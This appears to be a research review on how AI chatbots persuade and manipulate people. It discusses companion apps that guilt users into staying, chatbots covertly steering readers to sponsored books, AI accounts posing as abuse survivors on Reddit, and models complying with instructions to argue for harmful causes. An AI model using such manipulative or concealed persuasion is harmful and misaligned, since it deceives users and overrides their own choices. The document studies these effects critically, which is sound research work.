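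The neutral assistant's 28.3% is not a measure of unprompted manipulation, because Sabour and colleagues counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, and some people will change their minds after any discussion. They suggest that biases in the model may also have contributed, but they can't tell how much because they had no group that decided without an AI. The DeepMind study had such a group, but none of its real participants talked to a model without a goal. Neither trial can therefore show how far an ordinary assistant changes people's decisions compared with having no assistant.

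### Willingness to attempt persuasion

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot can recruit people for a terrorist group. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoid this problem by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, instructs a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from "cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping. A second model plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed to the statement, and a third judges whether each reply attempts to persuade.

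The results differ sharply between developers. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade the user on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on the set-up. The original prompt described the task as research and told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt on 75% of the harmful topics. With a setting that made it reason for longer, the rate fell from about 90% to about 25%.

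The propensity that Kowal and colleagues measure is a propensity to obey requests. The same Gemini model produced manipulative cues in 8.8% of replies in one DeepMind condition and complied with nearly all of FAR.AI's harmful requests. These findings don't conflict, because DeepMind counted manipulative tactics, whereas FAR.AI counted any message apparently aimed at changing a belief, including an honest argument for cake. A high score on the FAR.AI test is strong evidence that a model's safeguards against misuse are weak. A low score shows that the model refuses when openly asked to promote something terrible, but it is little evidence of whether the model will make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. In the 2025 paper, Kowal and colleagues themselves distinguish their direct instructions from cases where persuasion emerges covertly, for example when a model builds up trust over time.

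### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support, provide better evidence of what users encounter by default. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 trials per app, the researchers had GPT-4o write four ordinary messages to the chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

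Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of farewells drew at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, the wellbeing app Flourish, had none. Some tactics were mild, such as complaining that the user was leaving already. In other cases, the chatbot implied that the user was abandoning it, or role-played grabbing the user's arm.

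The audit shows what these products did in 2025 without any request from the user, but it can't show why. The behaviour might come from a company's instructions, from training, or from the personality a user wrote for a character, since several of the apps host user-made characters. The "users" in the audit were scripts with no history on the app, although the abstract describes the farewells as real.

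A rate per farewell also overstates how often these tactics occur, because most people leave without saying goodbye. In conversation data from Flourish, an older chatbot called Cleverbot and an earlier experiment, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. If the five apps were similar, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would include one of these tactics. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so heavy users would probably encounter the tactics more often.

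The team then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people were paid $3 to chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and wrote 0.2 messages. All five manipulative messages kept them longer. The most effective one, in which the companion mentioned that it had one more thing to say, kept them for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was the same whether the chat had lasted 5 or 15 minutes.

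These experiments show that a single message from an AI can keep people in a conversation after they say goodbye. In a sample of participants who kept writing, 75% said again that they were leaving, and the analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. But the participants said goodbye because the study told them to, and may have had no other reason to leave. Politeness may also explain part of the effect, since "one more thing" invites a reply, unlike "take care".

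In the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,137 people $1 each to imagine using an app from an invented company, read a two-line exchange and say how they would react. People who read the clingiest or most coercive replies were more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on either. That suggests companies could use the most effective tactic with little damage to their reputation. But these are first impressions of an imaginary product, and real users might tire of the tactic after seeing it repeatedly.

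### Why propensity and efficacy can't replace each other

Developers would find it convenient if propensity predicted efficacy, because they can count cues in simulated conversations before releasing a model, without recruiting anyone. Akbulut and colleagues considered this use and found no consistent relationship to support it. A little arithmetic shows why neither number settles the other. Let m be the share of conversations that contain manipulation, h the average change in belief that an honest conversation produces, and x the extra change that manipulation adds when it occurs:

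average change = h + m × x

A persuasion experiment measures efficacy, the left-hand side. A result of 8 points could come from a model that argues well and never manipulates (h = 8, m = 0), or from one that has no good arguments and manipulates in 40% of conversations, moving people by 20 points each time (h = 0, m = 0.4, x = 20). Likewise, a propensity of 40% could add 8 points or nothing, depending on x. Even when x is zero, each attempt does process harm, so a high propensity is harmful even if efficacy is low.

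A trial could measure all three by randomly assigning people to no assistant, an ordinary assistant, one with a goal, or one with a goal and tactics, then checking every conversation for manipulative cues. The ordinary assistant would be the hardest to study because few people would see a cue. If cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, as in DeepMind's simulations, only about 90 of every 1,000 people would see one in a five-reply conversation. Those 90 would not be a random sample, because what people say to a model affects how it responds.

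## Demand effects and paid participants

The efficacy figures in these experiments come from what paid volunteers tell researchers, and a volunteer can report a change of mind without having had one. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) is the classic account of why. An experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and others to take part in a short experiment. When those who agreed were told to do five push-ups, the first group typically asked "Why?" and the second "Where?" In another informal trial, volunteers were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, and they were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

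Orne concluded that volunteers want the study to succeed. They pick up clues about its purpose and, often without being aware of it, try to be a "good subject" whose answers support the hypothesis. This produces demand effects.

One clue he singled out is taking the same test twice with something in between, which is how most studies of AI persuasion work. Suppose a participant rates her support for a rent cap at 50, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for rent caps, and then sees the same slider again. She may not be convinced, but she can tell that her answer was supposed to change, and she loses nothing by moving the slider to 57.

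The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Orne suspected that clues to the researcher's hopes influence people most when they are subtle, and that people who become fully aware of those hopes "lean over backwards to be honest" and overcorrect. Some participants also distrust the experiment, like the subject who told Orne that "Psychologists always lie!" Someone who suspects that the chatbot has secret instructions may discount even its good arguments, or leave the slider where it is to show that a machine can't sway them.

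Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the study's purpose is less informative than it sounds. They know that saying yes could spoil their data, and the researcher would rather not hear it. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

### Where the bias cancels out

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because the treatment itself can supply the clue. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, write the problem as a sum, which for a chatbot study becomes:

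measured effect = true effect + demand in the chat group − demand in the control group

Demand effects cancel out when both groups feel the same pressure in the same direction. In the Levers study, the control group had no persuasive conversation and so no cue about which way to move, which means any demand effect in the chat group stays in the estimate. The one-sided cards in the Google DeepMind study put similar pressure on its control group, so some of the effect should cancel. Some should also cancel in comparisons between persuaders, because people who talked to a debater and people who talked to an AI could all see that the other side was trying to persuade them. Demand effects are therefore a bigger threat to the claim that a chatbot moves people by 9.4 points than to the claim that it moves them further than a human does.

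### Putting a bound on demand

We can't observe what participants would have answered if they had no wish to please. De Quidt and colleagues get around this by creating extra demand on purpose and measuring how much it matters. The method has four steps:

1. Run the experiment as usual.
2. Tell some participants in each group that the researchers expect a higher answer than people would normally give.
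3. Tell others in each group that the researchers expect a lower one.
4. Take the two resulting averages in each group as the upper and lower bounds on the answer people would give with no demand at all.

Take the invented study from earlier, where the chat group ended at 62 and the control group at 55, and add the two messages:

| Message to participants | Chat group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
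| None | 62 | 55 |
| "We expect higher" | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| "We expect lower" | 60.5 | 53.5 |

The smallest effect compatible with these figures is the low chat average minus the high control average, 60.5 − 56.5 = 4 points. The largest is the high chat average minus the low control average, 63.5 − 53.5 = 10 points. The apparent effect of 7 points could be off by 3 in either direction, but demand could not have produced all of it.

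De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or making a risky investment. Their "weak" message told participants that the researchers expected them to choose more, or less, than they normally would. Choices under the two versions differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the researchers couldn't distinguish the difference from zero. Their "strong" message told participants "You will do us a favor" if they chose more, or less, than normal. The average difference was then 0.6 standard deviations, and it reached 1.06 in one task.

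If ratings in the invented study have a standard deviation of 25 points, the weak gap is about 3 points, as in the table. The strong gap is 15 points, which would widen the bounds on the effect to between −8 and 22, so we couldn't tell whether the chatbot had any effect. De Quidt and colleagues think the weak version is enough for most studies, because stating the hypothesis outright should give participants a clearer signal than anything they could infer from an ordinary design.

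In one experiment, participants did a task twice, the second time with a strong request to change their response in a particular direction. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% went the other way. People playing for real money were no less responsive to such requests than people playing for imaginary money, so small stakes don't guarantee protection against demand effects.

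In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) used experiments closer to persuasion research, repeating five political science designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one design, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. The researchers told a random subset of respondents what they expected to find, but on average this made no difference to the results.

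Mummolo and Peterson then offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. In samples from a survey company, it had no effect. They also looked at "clever" respondents, who had worked out the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. At worst, these respondents would have inflated an effect of 18 points to about 21.

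Most later work is reassuring too. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, participants on Prolific who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their judgements or attitudes.

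Two results are reasons for more caution. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and finds an average shift towards the hypothesis of 0.21 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 5 points, more than half the average effect in the Levers study. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could manufacture a result. It found that strong demand never reversed a real difference but could create a false one online. Studies that look for effects of one or two points are most at risk.

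### Why a conversation is different

None of these experiments included a ten-minute back-and-forth conversation. I don't see how to apply their reassuring numbers to such conversations without strong assumptions.

Mummolo and Peterson attribute their results mainly to what respondents don't notice. Only a third guessed the hypothesis unaided, since each person sees one version of the material and would have to infer the others. Many were also inattentive and couldn't pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays the objection that an absence of demand effects may reflect only this inattention. By contrast, someone who has typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes has been paying attention, and the chatbot has made it obvious which way it is pushing them.

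The bounding method has a related weakness. It works only if the added message is a stronger signal than the one already contained in the experiment. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant's belief about what the researcher wants runs from −1 (certainly a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one). If the experiment points upwards with strength p and the added message has strength q, the belief becomes:

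(p + q) / (1 + pq) if the message also points up

(p − q) / (1 − pq) if the message points down

Suppose the chat is a very clear signal of what the researchers expect (p = 0.9), the message is a weaker one (q = 0.5), and complete certainty about what they expect would add 5 points to a rating. If the honest average in the chat group is 57.5, participants with no message will report 62, those told "we expect higher" will report 62.3, and those told "we expect lower" will report 61.1. Demand has added 4.5 points to the no-message rating, but the 1.2-point gap between the two message groups would suggest that it hardly matters. The honest average also lies outside the bounds of 61.1 and 62.3. A stronger message would avoid this error, but the bounds would then be too wide to be much use.

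In a conversation, participants may want to please the chatbot as well as the researchers. The chatbot may ask whether its argument has changed their minds, and someone who has politely agreed with it several times may feel awkward about reporting an unchanged opinion. Varying what participants are told about the researchers' expectations doesn't vary this pressure. People may also be polite to chatbots at home, so the pressure isn't purely a laboratory artefact, but polite agreement is not the same as a changed belief. An effect that is still measurable weeks later is harder to attribute to politeness.

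*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the standard recommendation to measure attitudes before and after treatment rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

### Telling people what the chatbot wants

A more direct test is to tell participants about the chatbot's aim and see whether the effect changes. Orchinik and Rand (2026) did this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Before the conversation, randomly selected participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

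Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. Across both experiments, the general warning reduced attitude change by 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%). The reduction looks smaller in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the confidence interval just included zero. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI overall.

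The 46% figure probably understates how much of the persuasion the warning removed. The chatbot argued against whatever position the participant started with, except near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the second time even if nothing happens in between, and this drift would have counted as movement towards the chatbot's side. A warning can't prevent drift, so if drift made up part of the total change, the warning must have removed more than 46% of the rest.

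These results do not fit well with the idea that participants are simply trying to please the researchers. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI had been instructed to argue for, so anyone trying to please the researchers would have known which way to move the slider. Instead, this group moved the slider less than the unwarned group did, and the reduction was about the same as among those who saw only the general warning.

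But a warning that AI can manipulate people may lead participants to infer that the researchers want them to resist. Part of the 46% could therefore be a demand effect in the opposite direction, and neither experiment can separate it from real scrutiny of the arguments.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated two things that a disclosure might reveal. They recruited 1,500 UK adults on Prolific and used the prompt that had worked best in the Levers study, on 60 issues where persuasion had been fairly strong. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the information around it changed:

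| What participants saw | Average change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label was redundant, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the AI's instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal. People who saw it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also didn't leave early, and wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds than the unlabelled group. Since the disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, we can't tell which part caused these differences.

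The same chatbot can therefore have an effect of 13 points or 6, depending on what people know about it, and real users often know little. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but knowing this made no difference in this experiment. People also do not reliably work out what else a chatbot is doing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot covertly steered participants towards sponsored products, and only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. When participants learned of the steering afterwards, the share who kept their chosen book instead of taking cash fell by only about 5 percentage points.

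The undisclosed condition therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of a covert campaign, and studies that warn people or recruit suspicious ones will underestimate it. For an advertiser's chatbot that openly states its purpose, the undisclosed condition gives an estimate that is too high. It is harder to say which condition best matches ordinary assistants, because their users have many different beliefs about what the developer wants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that a disclosure may have less effect as people get used to seeing it.

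### Who answers the surveys

Orchinik and Rand recruited through CloudResearch Connect, a paid research panel like Prolific. Members of such panels choose whether to join and which studies to take, and they often have long experience with surveys. Mechanical Turk workers also need good approval ratings to keep getting work, which gives them a reason to read instructions carefully and perhaps to please the researchers.

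An unrepresentative panel can still give the right average effect. Suppose average support for a carbon tax is 60 out of 100 among panel members and 48 among the public. If a conversation raises both averages by 7 points, the panel gives the wrong level of support but the right effect. If it raises the panel's average by 7 and the public's by 3, the effect is wrong too, and matching the panel's starting average to the public's wouldn't necessarily fix it. Starting support can itself limit the effect, because someone who starts at 96 can rise only four points.

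Political scientists have checked how often the second problem occurs by running the same survey experiments on convenience samples and national ones. Coppock and colleagues found that the treatment effects generally agreed, in large part because they varied little from one kind of person to another. This is good evidence for short texts and survey questions about politics, but weaker evidence for conversations that adapt to each person. In those conversations, traits such as loneliness or trust in AI could matter more than age or party, and no survey company balances its samples on those traits.

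De Quidt and colleagues compared a Mechanical Turk sample with an online panel built to match the US population. The two groups responded almost identically to demand messages. But about 65% of the representative panel failed a check that hid an instruction in a paragraph of text, compared with only 10% of the Mechanical Turk workers, which suggests that a demographically representative sample can still include many people who skim.

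Whether to exclude inattentive participants depends on the research question. Orchinik and Rand dropped 312 of the 2,361 people they recruited for their first experiment, and 144 of 1,555 for the second, because they failed checks for attention or for bots. The remaining sample is a reasonable stand-in for people who choose to talk to a chatbot, but it will overstate the effect on everyone a campaign contacts.

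Repeat participation is hard to avoid. By their fifth and sixth experiments, de Quidt and colleagues had nearly exhausted the active workers on Mechanical Turk and had to readmit earlier participants, so only about 36% of participants were new. Excluding the repeat participants barely changed the results. However, Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which experienced participants showed smaller treatment effects than newcomers. Someone who has talked with three argumentative chatbots in paid studies, and read three debriefings, has in effect been warned. If that warning carries over to the next study, its results will understate the effect on first-time users.

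A newer problem is that some participants may not be people. In 2025 Westwood showed that an AI agent could fill in online surveys, keep up a consistent identity and pass nearly all the usual attention checks. These checks can still catch careless people and crude bots, but passing them no longer establishes that a participant is human. In a persuasion study, one language model could end up trying to persuade another. If the fake participant answers at random or never changes its answers, it shrinks the measured effect. If it infers the study's purpose and reports the expected shift, it inflates the effect, as a human "good subject" would. We can't assume that these errors cancel out.

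### The Reddit experiment

Studying people who don't know they are in a study avoids both demand effects and paid panels. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind, even slightly, can award the successful comment a "delta". Over several months, the researchers posed as ordinary users and posted well over a thousand AI-written comments. Their personas included a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used a model to guess the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier writing on Reddit.

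The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. In a draft, the researchers claimed that the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as a human baseline. The reaction was harsh because nobody had agreed to take part, the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and people had discussed painful subjects with invented victims. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

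This study's results are a poor basis for estimating risk, though its design is close to List's natural field experiment, with real users who came to the forum for their own reasons. Without a published paper and data, nobody outside the team can check how it chose posts, counted deltas or handled deleted threads. The human baseline came from comments users chose to write on posts they picked, so the study didn't compare randomly assigned persuaders. People who post on r/changemyview are also unusual in the trait that matters most for a study of persuasion, because they have asked for someone to change their minds.

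Deltas have a similar demand problem. Posters award them in public, on a forum meant to reward good arguments, and a delta doesn't record how far their views moved or for how long. Because the accounts lied about who they were, a delta might also reflect sympathy for an invented survivor more than anything in the argument. A campaign willing to tell the same lies could exploit that sympathy, but the experiment can't separate its effect from what an openly labelled AI would achieve.

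## Stated attitudes and consequential behaviour

Reddit deltas and survey sliders both record what people say about their own views, and people can change their answers without changing their behaviour.

Webb and Sheeran (2006) measured part of this gap in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooling 47 experiments where a randomly assigned treatment changed what people intended to do. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Intentions are closer to action than opinions about a policy are, so a change on an opinion slider may affect behaviour even less.

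A chatbot can also change what people do without changing their stated attitudes. Suppose that 50 of 100 people support a petition, and 20 of those supporters would sign it if asked. One chatbot presents facts that raise the 50 non-supporters' ratings of the petition from 30 to 50 on a 0 to 100 scale. The average rating rises by 10 points, but no additional people sign. A second chatbot changes nobody's rating but gets 15 more supporters to sign. Measuring only attitudes would make the first chatbot look powerful and the second look harmless.

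### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured attitudes and actions in the same people. They recruited 14,779 UK adults on Prolific for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and assigned each participant one of eight real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants talked for about seven minutes to a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group of about a fifth instead talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

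Anyone who then said they were willing to sign could go to a petition page, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign group and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers changed the models, the prompts and two of the petitions between experiments, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The effect of one prompt used in both experiments rose from about 12 points to 16, so better prompts can't account for the whole increase.

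Other behaviours changed less. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus to the campaign group, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8p more. Participants could also raise money for the group by clicking the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI averaged 2.3 more clicks, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the child poverty petition. The chatbot's task was to get signatures, so these were side effects.

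The control group talked about something else, so part of the effect may come just from spending several minutes on the cause. A leaflet or a neutral discussion might have produced some of the same signatures.

### Whether attitude results predict signatures

If attitude studies are a good guide to behaviour, the chatbots that change attitudes most should also produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by correlating each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was not distinguishable from zero in either experiment. It was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first (five models, each with three types of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second.

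Thousands of people took part, but the sample sizes for this calculation are 15 and 8. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so there could still be a fairly strong positive relationship. Chance error in each condition's estimate also pulls a correlation towards zero. The signing effects in the second experiment ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

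Fifteen conditions are enough to detect a very close relationship. In the first experiment, how much participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on their support for the petition, and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. Attitudes and signing are therefore unlikely to be as closely linked as learning and attitudes. The correlation between attitudes and signing also compares conditions rather than people, so it can't show whether the participants whose opinions moved most were the ones who signed.

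The random assignment of prompts gives better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other prompts. The two raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least of the eight prompts, by 16.2 points against an average of about 20 for the others.

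The most likely reason is that the people whose attitudes changed were mostly not the people who were persuaded to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Facts about pig farming can persuade someone who has never thought about it, but someone who already agrees doesn't need more reasons and may simply never have acted. It may help that person more to plan when and how to sign, or to make a series of small promises that end in a pledge. Prompts built on those two techniques added 21.2 and 20.6 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the techniques added 23.7.

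This explanation came from an exploratory analysis, and the differences between strategies were modest. All eight prompts told the model to get a signature, and that shared aim may have mattered more than the technique. Still, leading people through escalating commitments, which gives them less to check than facts do, worked at least as well for getting signatures. This weakens the idea, drawn from the attitude studies, that chatbots persuade mainly by giving reasons.

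It also complicates the idea of harm. Helping a supporter sign a petition she already agrees with is hard to call manipulation, even if the effect is large. But a campaign that mobilises only its own side can change a political outcome without changing anyone's opinion, and an attitude survey would miss that effect.

### Giving away a bonus

The expert-persuaders study by Hackenburg and colleagues ended with a donation test. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm as before, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had collected over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is different from giving facts about the issue.

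Compared with a control conversation on a non-political subject, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The proportion of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more each.

The headline claim that AI was "more than three times as effective" is less certain than the AI's 14.7-point lead over the canvassers. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points, and the ratio varies greatly across that range. The lead doesn't depend on the control group, and its 95% confidence interval is 11.3 to 18.1 points.

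Participants in this experiment gave away money they had only just received. Drouvelis, Isen and Marx (2019) tested how much this affects giving in *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm*, with 217 volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Birmingham. The volunteers earned an average of £9.82 by solving word and arithmetic puzzles, and gave 82p of it, about 8%, to a children's hospice. The researchers then gave them an unexpected bonus, and those who received £1 donated an average of 38% of it.

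A separate group rated how most people would judge different donations. For a donation to count as at least "somewhat morally appropriate", a person with a £1 bonus had to give 50p, while a person who had earned £13 had to give £1. Carlsson, He and Martinsson (2013), in *Easy come, easy go*, also found that people donate more from a windfall than from earnings, both in the laboratory and outside it.

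This doesn't necessarily inflate the AI's effect, because the control group had the same £1 to give away. It does so only if people are also easier to persuade to give up money they feel less attached to. That seems likely to me, but the donation experiment can't settle it, because participants were never asked to give their own money. Making the same appeal for part of their hourly pay would be an inexpensive test.

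### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each chose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five current models.

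| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

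The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

The difference between the second and third rows is the fairest measure of the AI's persuasion, because both groups used the same interface. Instructions to promote raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points. Hiding the promotion made the chatbot much less effective, but the share was still about 14 points higher than with the neutral chatbot, and only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. By contrast, disclosing a political chatbot's aim and instructions in the UK experiment halved its effect on attitudes, although that disclosure was much fuller.

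The chatbots often undersold books without a sponsor by attaching caveats to them or describing them in one flat line. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more. The chatbots produced these tactics themselves in response to each reader, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice.

To check whether people valued the book they had picked, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because a test with about 400 people per group could easily miss a five-point drop. And since the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, people who preferred a dollar can't have cared much about which book they got. The experiment shows that a chatbot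 can steer a choice among unfamiliar books that someone else is paying for. Everyone had to pick a book and nobody spent their own money, so it doesn't show that a chatbot can make people buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

### From small actions to serious ones

These actions differ in how much a person gives up by taking them and in how easily the person can reverse them. The experiments do not include the most serious ones.

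| Action | Cost to the person | Can they undo it? | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sponsored ebook | None | Yes, by taking $1 instead | +34.4 pp against a neutral chatbot |
| Signing a petition | A little time, a name and an email address | Partly, by leaving the mailing list | +12.8 and +19.7 pp |
| Donating from a bonus | Up to £1 | No, but the loss is tiny | +21.3 pp of the bonus |
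| Voting for a candidate | Some time, and possibly years of a worse government | Not until the next election | Not measured |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine | Possibly serious illness | Sometimes not | Not measured |
| Moving savings | Possibly most of what they own | Often not | Not measured |

The experiments in the top three rows used different prompts and control groups, so we can't place their effects on a single scale and extrapolate to savings. The behavioural tasks in the Google DeepMind study don't support that extrapolation either, because their stakes were similarly small.

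People may well resist more when they have more to lose. They can take time to reconsider and check, whereas the ebook study told participants not to search the web for more about the books. All three studies also measured actions within minutes of the conversation, while a voter who talks to a chatbot in September has weeks to forget it or hear the other side before voting. The donation effect was no longer detectable when the researchers offered participants a new bonus months later.

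Researchers can't ethically try to talk patients out of taking their medicine, and because ballots are secret, they have to rely on voters' own reports of how they voted. But they could test decisions that involve more than £1, such as recurring donations from people's own accounts, or purchases with their own money and a full right to a refund. A trial could also randomly vary the delay between the conversation and the chance to act, which would show how much of the effect on signatures depends on people having the form already open.

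Serious decisions don't always take much effort. A person can send their savings to a fraudster about as quickly as they can sign a petition, and they can be talking to a chatbot as they do it. Resistance that depends on having time to reconsider would then offer little protection.

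## How quickly effects fade after one conversation

Researchers measured nearly all the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. Someone who votes or moves their savings a month later acts on whatever is left of the effect by then. Retention is the share of an immediate effect that is still measurable at a later date:

retention R = effect at follow-up ÷ effect straight after the conversation

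If a 10-point effect has shrunk to 4 points after a month, retention is 40%. The half-life is the time an effect takes to fall by half. When decay is exponential, meaning that the effect loses the same proportion in every week, one follow-up at time t is enough to calculate it:

half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/R)

### What the follow-ups found

The *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, is one of the few with a follow-up. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot for about six minutes in late summer 2024. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,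 reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

The table shows that result alongside follow-up results from three studies whose immediate effects appeared in earlier sections. Chen and colleagues' figures are in points on a five-point agreement scale.

| Study | Persuader | Delay | Effect at once | Effect later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
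| Chen and colleagues | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Levers study | GPT-4o | 1 month | Given only as a share | Given only as a share | 36% and 42% in two sets of chats |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbots for candidates | 1 month | 2 to 3 points | About 1 point | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | AI | Median 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
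| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | Humans | Median 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

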